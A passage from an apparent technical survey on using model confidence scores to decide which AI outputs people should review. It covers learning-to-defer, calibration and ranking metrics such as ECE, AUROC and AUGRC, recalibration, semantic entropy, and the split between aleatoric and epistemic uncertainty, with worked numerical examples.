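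| Task | Plain threshold | Separate estimates | Softmax loss | One-versus-all loss | New loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial data with an error-free solution | 88.2% | 91.8% | 89.1% | 91.8% | 97.9% |
| CIFAR-10, simulated person | 74.7% | 62.1% | 78.5% | 78.6% | 79.5% |
| CIFAR-10H, real annotators | 96.6% | 96.8% | 96.0% | 96.3% | 96.9% |
| Hate speech | 92.6% | 92.1% | 91.3% | 91.9% | 92.4% |
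| Photographs with heavy noise | 75.6% | 74.3% | 70.7% | 73.2% | 75.5% |
| Lung opacity on chest X-rays | 89.9% | 90.5% | 90.8% | 90.6% | 91.3% |

The deferral losses clearly outperformed the plain threshold where the researchers had simulated the person. On the nine tasks with recorded human answers, the plain threshold did better than the new loss on five and was never more than 1.4 points worse. On CIFAR-10H, the advantage that Mozannar and Sontag had reported for their loss disappeared with a different training set-up. Mozannar and colleagues recommend starting with separate estimates of the model's and the person's accuracy, although these outperformed the plain threshold on only three of the nine tasks.

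A likely reason is that the simulated people were perfect on some kinds of case and guessed on others. If a reviewer is about equally accurate on every case, *q* is constant, and ranking cases by *q* − *p* gives the same order as ranking them by the model's doubt. Learning to defer is worth the extra effort when reviewers have large and predictable weak spots.

### Several reviewers, and what to show them

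When there are several reviewers, the system estimates each one's chance of error, adds a penalty for asking that person, and picks the lowest total. The model can be one of the candidates. Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*, also have the system choose what extra information to give the reviewer. For example, one reviewer might err on 20% of cases with or without a patient's history, while another errs on 25% without it and 10% with it. If the penalty for obtaining the history equals five points of error, the best choice is the second reviewer with the history, at a total of 15 points.

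Training one part of the system to pick the reviewer and another to pick the extra information can lead to the wrong choice if their losses are multiplied. Montreuil and colleagues give an example in which one reviewer has an expected cost of 0.10 without extra information and 0.90 with it, while another has an expected cost of 0.20 either way. The first reviewer is the better choice because the system doesn't have to get the extra information. But training with a product of exponential losses favors the second, because the first reviewer's 0.90 counts against it even though the system would not use that option.

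Their alternative is to estimate each combination's error rate separately on the cases a fixed reference reviewer gets right and the cases that reviewer gets wrong. If the reference errs on 20% of all cases, and a combination errs on 10% of the cases the reference gets right and 60% of those it gets wrong, the combination's overall error rate is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 60% = 20%. Every training record shows whether the reference was right, so even records without the purchased information help. On a fact-checking task, at one setting of the fees, this lowered the average cost per case (errors plus fees) to 0.576, from 0.584 when every combination was scored directly. All the "experts" in this test were models, so it provides no evidence about people.

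### What the methods assume

Training requires the true answer to each case and the reviewer's answer, and the two must come from different sources. For chest X-rays, the consensus of three radiologists might serve as the true answer, with a fourth radiologist as the reviewer. Collecting both answers is expensive, and a new reviewer starts with no record. Madras and colleagues suggest pooling answers from many people, which works to the extent that those people share the same weaknesses. Joint training can reduce the data needed. With 2,000 training photographs and a simulated person, Mozannar and Sontag reached 70.1% accuracy with joint training, compared with 62.3% for separate estimates.

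The basic methods also treat the reviewer's accuracy on a given kind of case as fixed, but people tire and learn, and teams change. If the reviewer's accuracy on the Y cases fell from 99% to 75%, each deferral would lower expected accuracy by five percentage points, and the system would keep deferring until someone measured reviewer accuracy again. Operators therefore need to keep checking some reviewed cases against a trusted answer.

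The unconstrained rule also does not limit the reviewers' workload. It defers every case where the expected gain exceeds the cost of asking. At the deferral rate in the CIFAR-10H test, it would send about 4,800 of the 10,000 outputs in the running example to a team that can review 1,000.

### A fixed number of reviews

In *Differentiable Learning Under Triage*, Okati, De and Gomez-Rodriguez (2021) proved that the best rule under a fixed budget still depends on the difference between the model's and the person's expected loss. The system ranks cases by *q* − *p* and defers from the top until the budget runs out. The gain on the last case deferred replaces *c*/*w* in the deferral rule, so a smaller budget raises the threshold for deferring. If no remaining case has a positive gain, the system should leave the remaining reviews unused.

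The review budget also affects how to train the model. Okati and colleagues alternate between setting aside the training cases where people have the largest advantage, up to the budget, and training the model further on the rest. A second network then learns to recognise such cases, since nobody knows in advance who will be right on a new one. In a small artificial test with no effective limit on reviews, a model trained to handle everything had an average squared error of 0.0053 alone and 0.0020 when people took the cases where they did better. With a model trained for this division of labour, the error fell to 0.0009, but it rose to 0.0031 when people took the cases chosen for the general model instead. An operator who trains a model around particular reviewers may have to retrain it when they leave.

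A review budget can also cover several reviews of the same case. *The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (Raghu, Blumer and colleagues, 2019) examines how to divide doctors' effort among retinal photographs used to check for eye damage from diabetes. Doctors made errors on about 5.5% of the photographs and the algorithm on about 4%. Letting the algorithm decide some photographs alone and spreading the doctors' effort over the rest cut the error rate to about 3.5%. Part of the gain came from the roughly 5% of photographs on which doctors were less likely to err than the algorithm, and part from having several doctors grade the same photograph. In the deferral rule, this means that reviewing fewer cases can raise *q* for each one reviewed.

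Raghu and colleagues ranked the photographs in three ways. Ranking by the algorithm's uncertainty alone gave better results than using only the doctors or only the algorithm. Ranking by the predicted errors of both the doctors and the algorithm did better, and ranking by the true difference in their error rates, which is known only in hindsight, did much better still.

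## Measuring whether confidence picks the right cases for review

An operator choosing between two confidence scores needs a metric that predicts how useful each would be for directing review. Researchers most often report expected calibration error, the Brier score or AUROC. All three require only a confidence value and a right-or-wrong mark for each answer in a test set, but they measure different things.

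Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average distance between confidence and accuracy. To calculate it, sort the answers into bins by confidence, such as 80–90% and 90–100%. For each bin *b*, take the gap between the share of right answers, acc(*b*), and the average confidence, conf(*b*). Then average the gaps, weighting each by the bin's share of all *N* answers:

ECE = Σ (*n*(*b*)/*N*) × |acc(*b*) − conf(*b*)|

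The expected calibration error (ECE) depends on how the confidence scores are binned. Suppose half of a model's answers have 85% confidence and are right 95% of the time, while the other half have 95% confidence and are right 85% of the time. With bins ten points wide, the ECE is 0.10. With bins twenty points wide, both halves fall into one bin, the gaps between confidence and accuracy cancel, and the ECE is zero, even though the scores rank the less accurate answers higher.

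The Brier score is the average squared distance between the confidence *p* and the outcome *y*, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier = (1/*N*) Σ (*p* − *y*)²

A lower Brier score is better. A model gets its best expected score by reporting its true chance of being right, so developers also use the Brier score as a training reward. The score combines calibration, discrimination and overall accuracy, so a change in it doesn't show which of them changed.

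AUROC measures only the ranking. With *s*⁺ for the confidence of a random right answer and *s*⁻ for that of a random wrong one,

AUROC = P(*s*⁺ > *s*⁻) + ½ P(*s*⁺ = *s*⁻).

*How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses AUROC to compare stated confidence with agreement between samples. Neither can be read directly as a probability, because stated confidence is often on the wrong scale and agreement among a few samples can take only a few values.

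### Two models and a thousand reviews

Suppose two models each produce the 10,000 outputs of the running example, with 500 errors. Model A always gives 95% confidence. Model B gives 99% on 9,000 outputs, of which 200 are wrong, and 90% on the other 1,000, of which 300 are wrong.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| ECE (lower is better) | 0 | 0.031 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.0475 | 0.0447 |
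| AUROC (higher is better) | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| Errors found in 1,000 reviews | about 50 | 300 |

Model B is overconfident in both groups. Answers it gives with 99% confidence are right 97.8% of the time, and those it gives with 90% confidence are right only 70% of the time. But reviewers who start with its least confident answers find six times as many errors as they would with Model A, where they would have to choose answers at random. Model A has the better ECE even though Model B is more useful for choosing what to review, and their Brier scores differ by only 6%.

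With a fixed number of reviews, calibration makes no difference, but it matters in three other situations.

One is a threshold set in advance, such as the 75% that Chow's rule gives when an error costs four times as much as a review. Model B never reports confidence below 90%, so reviewers would check none of its answers. Yet 30% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are wrong, and reviewing them would cost less than leaving the errors in place.

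Calibration also matters when someone has to state the remaining risk. After the 1,000 reviews, Model B's scores imply about 90 errors among the 9,000 unreviewed outputs, but there are actually 200.

In the third situation, some errors cost more than others. Suppose an error in a drug dose costs fifty times as much as a review, and an error in a product description costs four times as much. Model B is 99% confident in a dose and 90% confident in a description. Multiplying the cost of each error by its stated probability gives an expected cost of 0.5 reviews for the dose and 0.4 for the description, so neither seems worth checking, and the dose seems more urgent. With the true error rates, the expected costs are 1.1 and 1.2 reviews, so both are worth checking, and the description should come first.

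A low ECE doesn't guarantee accurate estimates of such losses, because ECE describes groups of answers and losses vary from case to case. Vasilyev and colleagues proved that the average error in the estimated loss is at most the largest possible loss times the average error in the probabilities for individual cases. Model A's errors on individual cases can be large even though its ECE is zero.

Calibration can get much worse while discrimination barely changes. Saka (2026), in *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction*, had Claude Opus 4.8 estimate whether the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation in each of 200 cases. Asking the model directly gave an ECE of 0.158 and an AUROC, here for ranking violations above non-violations, of 0.830. Combining its paragraph-by-paragraph scores with formulas for weighing evidence raised the ECE to 0.457 but lowered the AUROC only to 0.816.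 The formulas assumed that about 90% of cases were violations, as in the training data, but only half of the test cases were. A shift in all the probabilities would still matter to an operator who reviews the cases nearest 50%, because it changes which cases those are.

### Correcting the numbers after training

Developers can often repair calibration without retraining the model. They use labelled cases the model hasn't seen to fit a function that converts raw confidence into corrected confidence, then apply it to later answers. Temperature and Platt scaling, which Shen used, adjust the odds. Isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases, so all scores on the same step get the same corrected value.

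For Model B, Platt scaling can remove all of the calibration error. Raising the odds to the power 1.22 and dividing them by 6.3 turns 99% into about 97.8% and 90% into about 70%. The ECE falls to zero and the Brier score to 0.0406, but the AUROC stays at 0.76 and reviewers read the same 1,000 outputs. *Auditing the Judge* (Gulati and Wunder, 2026) points out that any strictly increasing correction leaves the AUROC and the choice of outputs for review unchanged.

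Isotonic regression can slightly change how answers are ranked by confidence, because answers on the same step of the fitted function get the same score and the operator has to choose among them at random. In *Hallucination-Resistant, Domain-Specific Research Assistant with Self-Evaluation and Vector-Grounded Retrieval* (2025), isotonic regression lowered the ECE of a research assistant's scores from 0.325 to 0.164. The area under the risk-coverage curve only moved from 0.079 to 0.076, because it depends on the ranking of the scores and not on their scale.

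Temperature scaling can also reorder cases when there are more than two possible answers. For example, a model might give the three possible answers 62%, 19% and 19% in one case, and 60%, 40% and almost nothing in another. A temperature of 2 changes the top probabilities to 47% and 55%, which reverses the order of the two cases. Accuracy stays the same, because temperature scaling never changes the order of the answers within a case, as Mattei and Loureiro (2026) show in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*.

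Correcting a model's confidence scores can greatly improve their calibration. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) tested a 110-layer image classifier with an ECE of 16.5% on CIFAR-100. Temperature scaling reduced the ECE to 1.3% and isotonic regression reduced it to 5.0%. A more flexible correction, with thousands of fitted parameters, raised it to 25.5% because it overfitted the small set of labelled cases.

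Even temperature scaling can go wrong if the labelled set is too small. Mattei and Loureiro note that when the model makes no errors on that set, the best-fitting temperature is zero, which raises every confidence score to 100%. They suggest forbidding corrections that make the model more confident.

Ranking is harder to repair than calibration. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, 2026) compared more than ten confidence methods on 347,496 answers with written reasoning from six models. The best ranking score (AUROC 0.672) and the best calibration score (ECE 0.148) came from different methods. An operator with a fixed number of reviews should use the method that ranks better, and recalibrate it if the confidence scores also need to match actual accuracy.

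### Measures made for allocating reviews

The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) averages the error rate among unreviewed answers over every possible coverage. It is 0.050 for Model A and 0.024 for Model B. Unlike AUROC, it also depends on the model's accuracy.

Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, found that AURC gives too much weight to a few errors at the top of the confidence ranking. At very low coverage, the error rate is calculated over only a few answers, so the curve starts at 100% if the most confident answer is wrong. With 20 answers, moving an error from first place to second lowers AURC by 0.05, while moving it from 19th to 20th lowers it by 0.0026. Hardly any operator would review 95% of cases, yet that end of the curve has the most influence on AURC. In one test on CIFAR-10, the method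 with the better AURC was less accurate and worse at ranking its errors. The other method had a few very confident errors, mostly on ambiguous or mislabelled photographs.

Their alternative, AUGRC, divides the number of unreviewed errors by all cases, including the reviewed ones, before averaging over coverage. Each place in the ranking then counts equally. With *a* for accuracy,

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × *a* × (1 − *a*) + ½(1 − *a*)².

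This gives 0.025 for Model A and 0.0125 for Model B. If the operator picked a coverage at random, unreviewed errors would make up an average of 2.5% of all Model A's outputs and 1.25% of Model B's. Switching from AURC to AUGRC changed which of 13 confidence methods ranked in the top three on five of six datasets.

AUGRC and AUROC still average over budgets that the operator will never use. Gulati and Wunder proved that AUROC is a rescaled average of the share of errors found at every budget from zero to 100%, so a budget of 80% counts as much as one of 5%. On mathematics problems, they compared the probability that a model gave to "yes" when asked whether its answer was correct with a score from a probe reading the model's activations during the same check. For Qwen2.5-7B on school-level problems, the AUROCs were 0.873 for the model's judgement and 0.858 for the probe, a difference that was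 not statistically significant. But a reviewer with time to check 5% of the answers would find 40% of the errors using the probe and 31% using the model's judgement. At a budget of 20%, there was no clear difference.

The share of errors found should be reported alongside the largest share that review could have found. Llama 3.1 8B got 49.4% of the harder problems wrong, so reviewing 5% of its answers could find at most 10.1% of its errors. The answers the probe selected contained 10.1% of the errors, so almost all of those answers were wrong.

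An evaluation needs to report the share of all cases sent to review as well as the share of errors caught. Saka reports that a system sent 72.1% of would-be errors to a person before tuning and 96.3% after. The other published figures imply that it sent people about 73% of all cases before tuning and about 84% after, so the untuned system caught no more errors than a random selection of the same number of cases would have.

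Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation*, proposed measures that include the workload from the start. Review efficiency is the share of reviewed cases that the model got wrong. If reviewers are always right,

accuracy after review = accuracy before review + share reviewed × review efficiency.

For Model B, this is 95% + 10% × 30% = 98%, compared with 95.5% for Model A. Kivlichan and colleagues trained classifiers to spot toxic comments on Wikipedia discussion pages, then used them on comments from news sites. The standard model's Brier score improved from 0.055 on Wikipedia to 0.025 on the news sites, although the model was much worse there at telling toxic comments from harmless ones. The score probably improved because toxic comments were rarer on the news sites. On the news comments, a training method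 that gave worse Brier scores gave better results after moderators reviewed the selected cases.

If costs differ, the natural measure is the total cost of reviews and remaining errors. Suppose every error costs as much as four reviews. With no review, the 500 errors cost the equivalent of 2,000 reviews. Using Model B's scores to choose 1,000 outputs for review reduces the total to 1,800. Using Model A's scores raises it to 2,800, because they select outputs no better than chance and the reviews find too few errors to offset their own cost.

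An oracle comparison accounts for reviewers' mistakes. The oracle is a hypothetical selector that knows in advance which errors the reviewers would correct and which right answers they would spoil. In the running example, reviewers who correct 70% of wrong outputs and spoil 5% of right ones remove a net 175 errors, as they would with Model B's ranking. With the same 1,000 reviews, the oracle would remove 350 errors, while random selection would add about 13 errors. Model B's ranking therefore achieves about half of the possible improvement over random selection.

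Gulati and Wunder made the same comparison with extra computation in place of reviewers. They let the probe choose a tenth of the problems, had the model solve those five more times and took the majority answer. The probe achieved 66% of the oracle's improvement over random selection for Gemma 3 12B and 26% for Llama 3.1 8B. No real selector can reach 100%, because the oracle's choices are based on which answers will change, and that depends partly on luck. A low percentage can mean that the score identifies wrong answers well but doesn't reliably pick out those that extra computation would correct.

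### What to report

The best measure depends on how the operator will use the scores.

| Deployment | What to report |
|---|---|
| A team can check a fixed number of cases | Errors found with that number, next to the random and maximum figures |
| People check everything below a set confidence | Coverage and error rate above that threshold |
| Some errors cost much more than others | Total cost of remaining errors and reviews |
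| Reviewers often make mistakes | Accuracy after review, and the share of the oracle's improvement achieved |
| Developers release a model for many unknown uses | Accuracy, AUROC, ECE, and errors found at several budgets |

Agents that can stop partway through a task to ask a question need a measure of their own, such as Ask-F1.

Operators should test confidence measures on cases like those they will face. When Gulati and Wunder trained the probe on one set of mathematics problems and used it on another, its AUROC was 0.04 to 0.27 lower than that of a probe trained on the new set. The transferred probe also did worse than the model's own judgement in five of six comparisons. The models' numerical precision and maximum answer length also changed, so the new problems may not be the only cause. Once a system is in use, operators need to audit a random sample of unreviewed cases to estimate how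 many errors remain in them.

Developers currently publish few calibration figures. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, September 2026) found none in the public reports for nine recent model families: GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Llama 3, Qwen3, Gemma 3, GPT-OSS and OLMo 3. OpenAI's earlier report on GPT-4 did include them. The paper describes its review as an illustration and says it may have missed isolated cases.

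They want every benchmark result to come with a calibration score, and they consider AUROC less useful for deployment because it doesn't measure whether the confidence numbers are meaningful. For an operator with a fixed number of reviews, AUROC is more useful, because a calibration score alone would wrongly rank Model A above Model B. Developers could publish both without collecting more data, because AUROC uses the same confidences and right-or-wrong marks as ECE.

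## Disagreement between repeated answers as a warning sign

Token probabilities can mislead when a model answers in its own words. Asked for the capital of France, a model might write "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". If it splits its probability evenly among the three, each gets only a third, even though the model puts all its probability on Paris. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (Dixon, 2026) gives a clinical example in which "urgent review" and "immediate escalation" mean the same thing. The two phrases get probabilities of 45% and 15% with one version of the prompt, and 20% and 40% with an equivalent version. The most likely phrase changes, but the probability of their shared meaning is 60% both times.

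Checking whether repeated answers agree avoids this problem. The simplest method, self-consistency, takes the most common answer and uses its share of the samples as the confidence score. This works well for numbers and multiple-choice letters, which a program can match exactly. For longer text, *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes SelfCheckGPT, which samples several outputs and looks for sentences that the other samples contradict. In 2023, Kuhn and colleagues introduced semantic entropy, which groups free-text answers by meaning and measures how widely they spread across the groups.

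### How to compute semantic entropy

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) developed the method further and tested it widely in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. Their procedure has four steps.

1. Sample ten answers to the same question, at a temperature high enough for them to vary.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, which means that if either is true, the other must be true as well. The question counts as context, so "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" go in one group. A language model makes these judgements, comparing each new answer with one member of each existing group.
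3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group, and rescale the totals so that they sum to one. If the probabilities are unavailable, use each group's share of the samples instead.
4. Compute the entropy of the groups, where *P*(*c*) is the probability of group *c*:

SE = −Σ *P*(*c*) ln *P*(*c*)

Suppose the ten answers fall into groups of seven, two and one. The three terms are 0.25, 0.32 and 0.23, so the semantic entropy is about 0.80 nats (the unit of entropy with natural logarithms). It would be ln 10, or 2.30 nats, if all ten answers had different meanings, and zero if they all had the same meaning, even if they were all wrong.

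Entropy also depends on how the minority answers are divided. Self-consistency gives 70% confidence whether the groups are 7, 2 and 1 or 7, 1, 1 and 1, but the entropy is higher in the second case, at 0.94 nats.

### The first large test

The method is meant to detect what Farquhar and colleagues call confabulations, which are wrong and arbitrary answers, so the same prompt may produce a different answer when run again. For example, when asked what the cancer drug sotorasib targets, a model sometimes named the right variant of a protein and sometimes a wrong one.

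They tested six models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They used 400 test questions from each of five datasets, which covered trivia, general knowledge, biology, Google searches and school mathematics. They left out the reference passages that accompany some of the questions, because the models made too few errors when given these passages. The table gives the average AUROC over the 30 combinations of model and dataset.

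| Confidence score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| P(True), with worked examples in the prompt | 0.698 |
| Entropy without grouping by meaning | 0.691 |
| Probe trained on right and wrong answers | 0.687 |

Grouping answers by meaning therefore improved on plain entropy by about 0.10. Semantic entropy needed no labelled answers, and the probe got worse when trained on questions from a different dataset. When the models declined the questions they were least certain about, semantic entropy also gave the highest accuracy on the rest, averaged over all possible cut-offs. Using counts instead of probabilities worked about as well, so the method can also be used with models that only return text. P(True) improved with model size, so its disadvantage may be smaller on today's much larger models.

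A long passage needs extra steps, because two biographies of the same person can differ simply by covering different facts. Farquhar and colleagues had a language model split each biography into separate claims and, for each claim, write six questions it might answer. GPT-4, which had written the biographies, then answered each question three more times, so checking one claim took 18 new answers. Each claim's score was the semantic entropy of the new answers together with the original claim, averaged over the six questions. They tried this on biographies of 21 little-known people, which contained 150 claims, 45 of them false. The method ranked the claims better than P(True) or simply asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true, although P(True) was slightly more accurate once the least certain 20% of claims were removed. Most of the method's mistakes came from badly targeted questions.

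### Rejecting uncertain answers in radiology

In *Hallucination filtering in radiology vision-language models using discrete semantic entropy*, Wienholt, Caselitz and colleagues (2026) measured how accuracy changes at specific entropy thresholds. They gave GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, two older OpenAI models, 706 questions about medical images and sampled 15 answers to each. At the stricter threshold, they rejected any question whose entropy was above a quarter of the maximum, which is about the entropy of answers split evenly between two meanings.

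GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 51.7% on all the questions to 76.3% on the 334 it kept. These figures imply that the 372 rejected questions accounted for about 262 of its 341 errors, or 77%, compared with 53% for a random selection of that size. GPT-4.1 kept 499 questions, and its accuracy rose from 54.8% to 68.3%. (The abstract gives 63.8%, which doesn't match the paper's results for the two datasets.) The 207 questions it rejected accounted for about half of its errors.

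The threshold helped little on the hardest questions, which asked what was abnormal in an image. GPT-4.1 got 12.8% of these 125 questions right. It gave consistent answers to 31 of them, and only three of those answers were right.

Wienholt and colleagues removed the rejected questions, so their results don't show whether radiologists would have answered them correctly. Farquhar and colleagues didn't give the uncertain answers to reviewers either. Studies in which people review answers flagged by semantic entropy appear to be very rare, so there is little direct evidence that this flagging improves decisions when a person takes over.

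### Mistakes in grouping

If the grouping step separates answers that mean the same thing, the entropy is too high and reviewers spend time on answers that are right. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, by Farquhar and colleagues in Oxford's OATML group, describes a question about when a television service was launched. Some answers gave "1998" and others "1 October 1998", so the method gave a high uncertainty score. Grouping answers that differ in meaning can hide an error. In another of the paper's examples, a question about which organ encephalitis inflames, the system grouped "brain" and "central nervous system" as the same answer.

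Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, argue that such mistakes are the main limit on these methods. Standard entailment models gave an average similarity of only 0.29 to pairs of correct answers that differed greatly in length. General-purpose sentence-similarity models made the opposite error, giving 0.91 to pairs of answers that were identical except for the key fact.

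They therefore trained a small model to make the comparison. They sampled answers to the same question, had another model mark them right or wrong, and trained the small model to place right answers close together and far from wrong ones. Using it in existing methods improved 120 of 126 test results. The best version had a mean AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.68 for the best existing method. The small model also processes each answer once instead of processing them in pairs.

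### Cost, sample size and temperature

OATML estimates that semantic entropy takes roughly ten times as much computation as answering once, and considers about five samples enough. Taking five samples for each of the 10,000 outputs in the running example would mean generating 50,000 extra answers and then comparing them.

Semantic entropy probes, which Kossen and colleagues introduced in 2024, estimate semantic entropy with less computation. Developers first compute semantic entropy for a set of training questions by sampling, then train a probe to predict it from the model's activations. The probe then needs only a single pass through the model for each new question, which avoids a five- to tenfold overhead, according to *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026). The training questions don't need known answers because the probe learns to predict entropy rather than correctness. For the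 same reason, it will tend to miss the errors that semantic entropy misses.

Using fewer samples also saves money but makes disagreement harder to see. If a model gives a different answer one time in ten, five samples will all agree 59% of the time, and ten samples will all agree 35% of the time.

A small sample also makes self-consistency overconfident. Suppose a model is equally likely to give either of two answers. Each answer's true share is 50%, but the share of whichever appears more often averages 62% in ten samples and 75% in two, because the answer that comes out ahead has been favoured by chance. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering*, avoid this by choosing the answer with one batch of samples and measuring its share in another.

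Farquhar and colleagues found that the details of sampling made little difference, but a low temperature can hide disagreement. Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, sampled ten answers to each of 790 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. At a temperature of 1, all ten answers fell into one group on 40% of the questions. The share was 62% at a temperature of 0.3 and 38% at 1.5, so raising the temperature above 1 barely helped. The grouping method mattered more. Grouping answers by shared word pairs produced the 40% figure, while grouping them by similarity of meaning raised it to 79%. Liu attributes much of this uniformity to preference training. When all the answers to a question fall into one group, the entropy is zero, so it cannot rank such questions.

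### Agreement in reasoning models

Reasoning models write out a long chain of steps before answering, so each extra sample takes a lot of compute. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* compares self-consistency with stated confidence on three open reasoning models, the largest with about 30 billion parameters. Most questions were multiple-choice and the rest had numerical answers, so the answers did not need to be grouped by meaning. The table gives the average AUROC.

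| Confidence score | Mathematics | Science and engineering | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, one sample | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| Stated confidence, eight samples | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Self-consistency, eight samples | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Average of both scores, two samples | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |
| Average of both scores, eight samples | 0.884 | 0.820 | 0.770 |

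Two samples with both scores gave a better ranking than eight samples with either score alone. Agreement is less informative here, possibly because a reasoning model may already try and discard several answers within one sample. In a direct comparison on one model, self-consistency was much weaker when the model reasoned at length than when it reasoned briefly. Law was an exception to the averages. With eight samples, self-consistency reached 0.668 in law and stated confidence only 0.594.

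Agreement between repeated answers looks better when judged by calibration. Wang and colleagues tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Mistral on three sets of open-ended questions, and the share of matching answers in the second batch was better calibrated than stated confidence in most cases. Combining agreement with stated confidence still looks better when the number of reviews is fixed.

### Errors that repeat in every sample

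Repeated sampling can reveal an error only if the model's answers vary. A model that has learned a common misconception, or that makes the same reasoning mistake each time, may give the same wrong answer in every sample. Farquhar said in a statement from the University of Oxford (2024) that the method won't catch consistent mistakes.

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) sampled 15 answers to each question a model had got wrong and separated the errors that appeared every time from those that varied. On four models and two sets of questions, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 for telling right answers from errors that varied, but 0.36 to 0.54 for telling them from errors that appeared every time. The AUROC can fall below 0.5 because errors that appear every time have almost no entropy, while some right answers vary, so semantic entropy ranks these errors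 among the safest answers.

Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many errors that repeated, or slightly more. Sampling may therefore catch a smaller share of the remaining errors as models improve. If 200 of the 500 errors in the running example repeated every time, they would rank alongside the most consistent right answers, and a reviewer who started with the highest-entropy answers would reach them last.

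Semantic entropy does badly on TruthfulQA for this reason. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.58 there, compared with 0.77 to 0.92 for probes trained to recognise right answers. The same problem can occur with code. In an example from *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation* (2026), Qwen3-8B wrote three programs with the same counting mistake, so their semantic entropy was zero. Disagreement appeared only when the researchers pooled these programs with others from an ensemble of models.

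## Lack of knowledge, ambiguity and chance: which uncertainty a person can resolve

A model may split its answers evenly between two possibilities because it lacks a fact, because the question has two meanings, or because the outcome is random. Semantic entropy is the same in all three situations, but a reviewer can't help with all of them.

Researchers usually divide uncertainty into two kinds. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, and more information could remove it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance or ambiguity in the case itself, and more knowledge of the same kind would not remove it. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) illustrates the difference with a weather forecaster. A forecaster who is very certain that the chance of rain is 50% still has aleatoric uncertainty about whether it will rain. One who puts the chance at 20% with little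 confidence, because data are scarce, also has epistemic uncertainty about that figure.

The standard way to separate them starts with several models that all fit the training data, weighted by how credible each one is. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, give the formula, which in words is

entropy of the averaged prediction = average entropy of the models' predictions + mutual information.

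The average entropy is the aleatoric part, and the mutual information is the epistemic part. The mutual information measures how much the uncertainty about the answer would fall, on average, if someone found out which model was right. The table applies the formula to a yes-or-no question and two equally credible models, with entropy in nats.

| Chance of "yes" in each model | Total | Average entropy (aleatoric) | Mutual information (epistemic) |
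|---|---|---|---|
| 100% and 0% | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |
| 50% and 50% | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 90% and 10% | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |

The averaged prediction is 50% in every row, so the total entropy is always ln 2, or 0.693. If the models assign 100% to opposite answers, each has zero entropy, and the total comes entirely from their disagreement. If both predict 50%, finding out which model is right would leave the prediction at 50%.

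Because a deployed language model is a single model, the mutual information is zero, as Lin and colleagues point out. The formula therefore counts all of the model's uncertainty as aleatoric, even when the model lacks a fact. Most methods don't try to separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs* (2024) reports that 62% of existing work measures only total uncertainty.

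### Four requests

Suppose a model is torn between two equally likely answers to each of these requests.

| Request | Usual label | Who has the missing information |
|---|---|---|
| In which year did a small town's bridge open? | Epistemic | Anyone with the town's records |
| Will a fair coin land heads tomorrow? | Aleatoric | Nobody |
| When did the first Harry Potter film come out? | Aleatoric | Usually the user, who knows which country they mean |
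| Write a post announcing a research job. | Disputed | The user, who knows what the post is for |

A reviewer can answer the question about the bridge only if they know the town or can search its records. If the model can search the same records, it may not need the reviewer.

A reviewer has a 50% chance of predicting the coin toss correctly, the same as the model, so a review takes up the reviewer's time without improving accuracy. A review can help if someone has already tossed the coin and looked at it. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs*, note that even a future toss would be partly predictable to someone who knew the coin's full physical state.

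The Harry Potter question comes from *Position* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025), which reports that 56% of the test questions in one collection of Google queries are ambiguous in this way. A film historian who knows every release date would still have to guess which country the user means, but the user can answer that in one word. Users don't always have the missing information, though. Someone who asks about a drug dose may not know how well the patient's kidneys work.

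Nguyen-Hien and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for a job post. The user may want 250 friendly words for recent graduates or a formal notice for a university website, and a reviewer who works for the AI company can only guess which. Kirchhof and colleagues consider this kind of uncertainty neither strictly aleatoric nor strictly epistemic.

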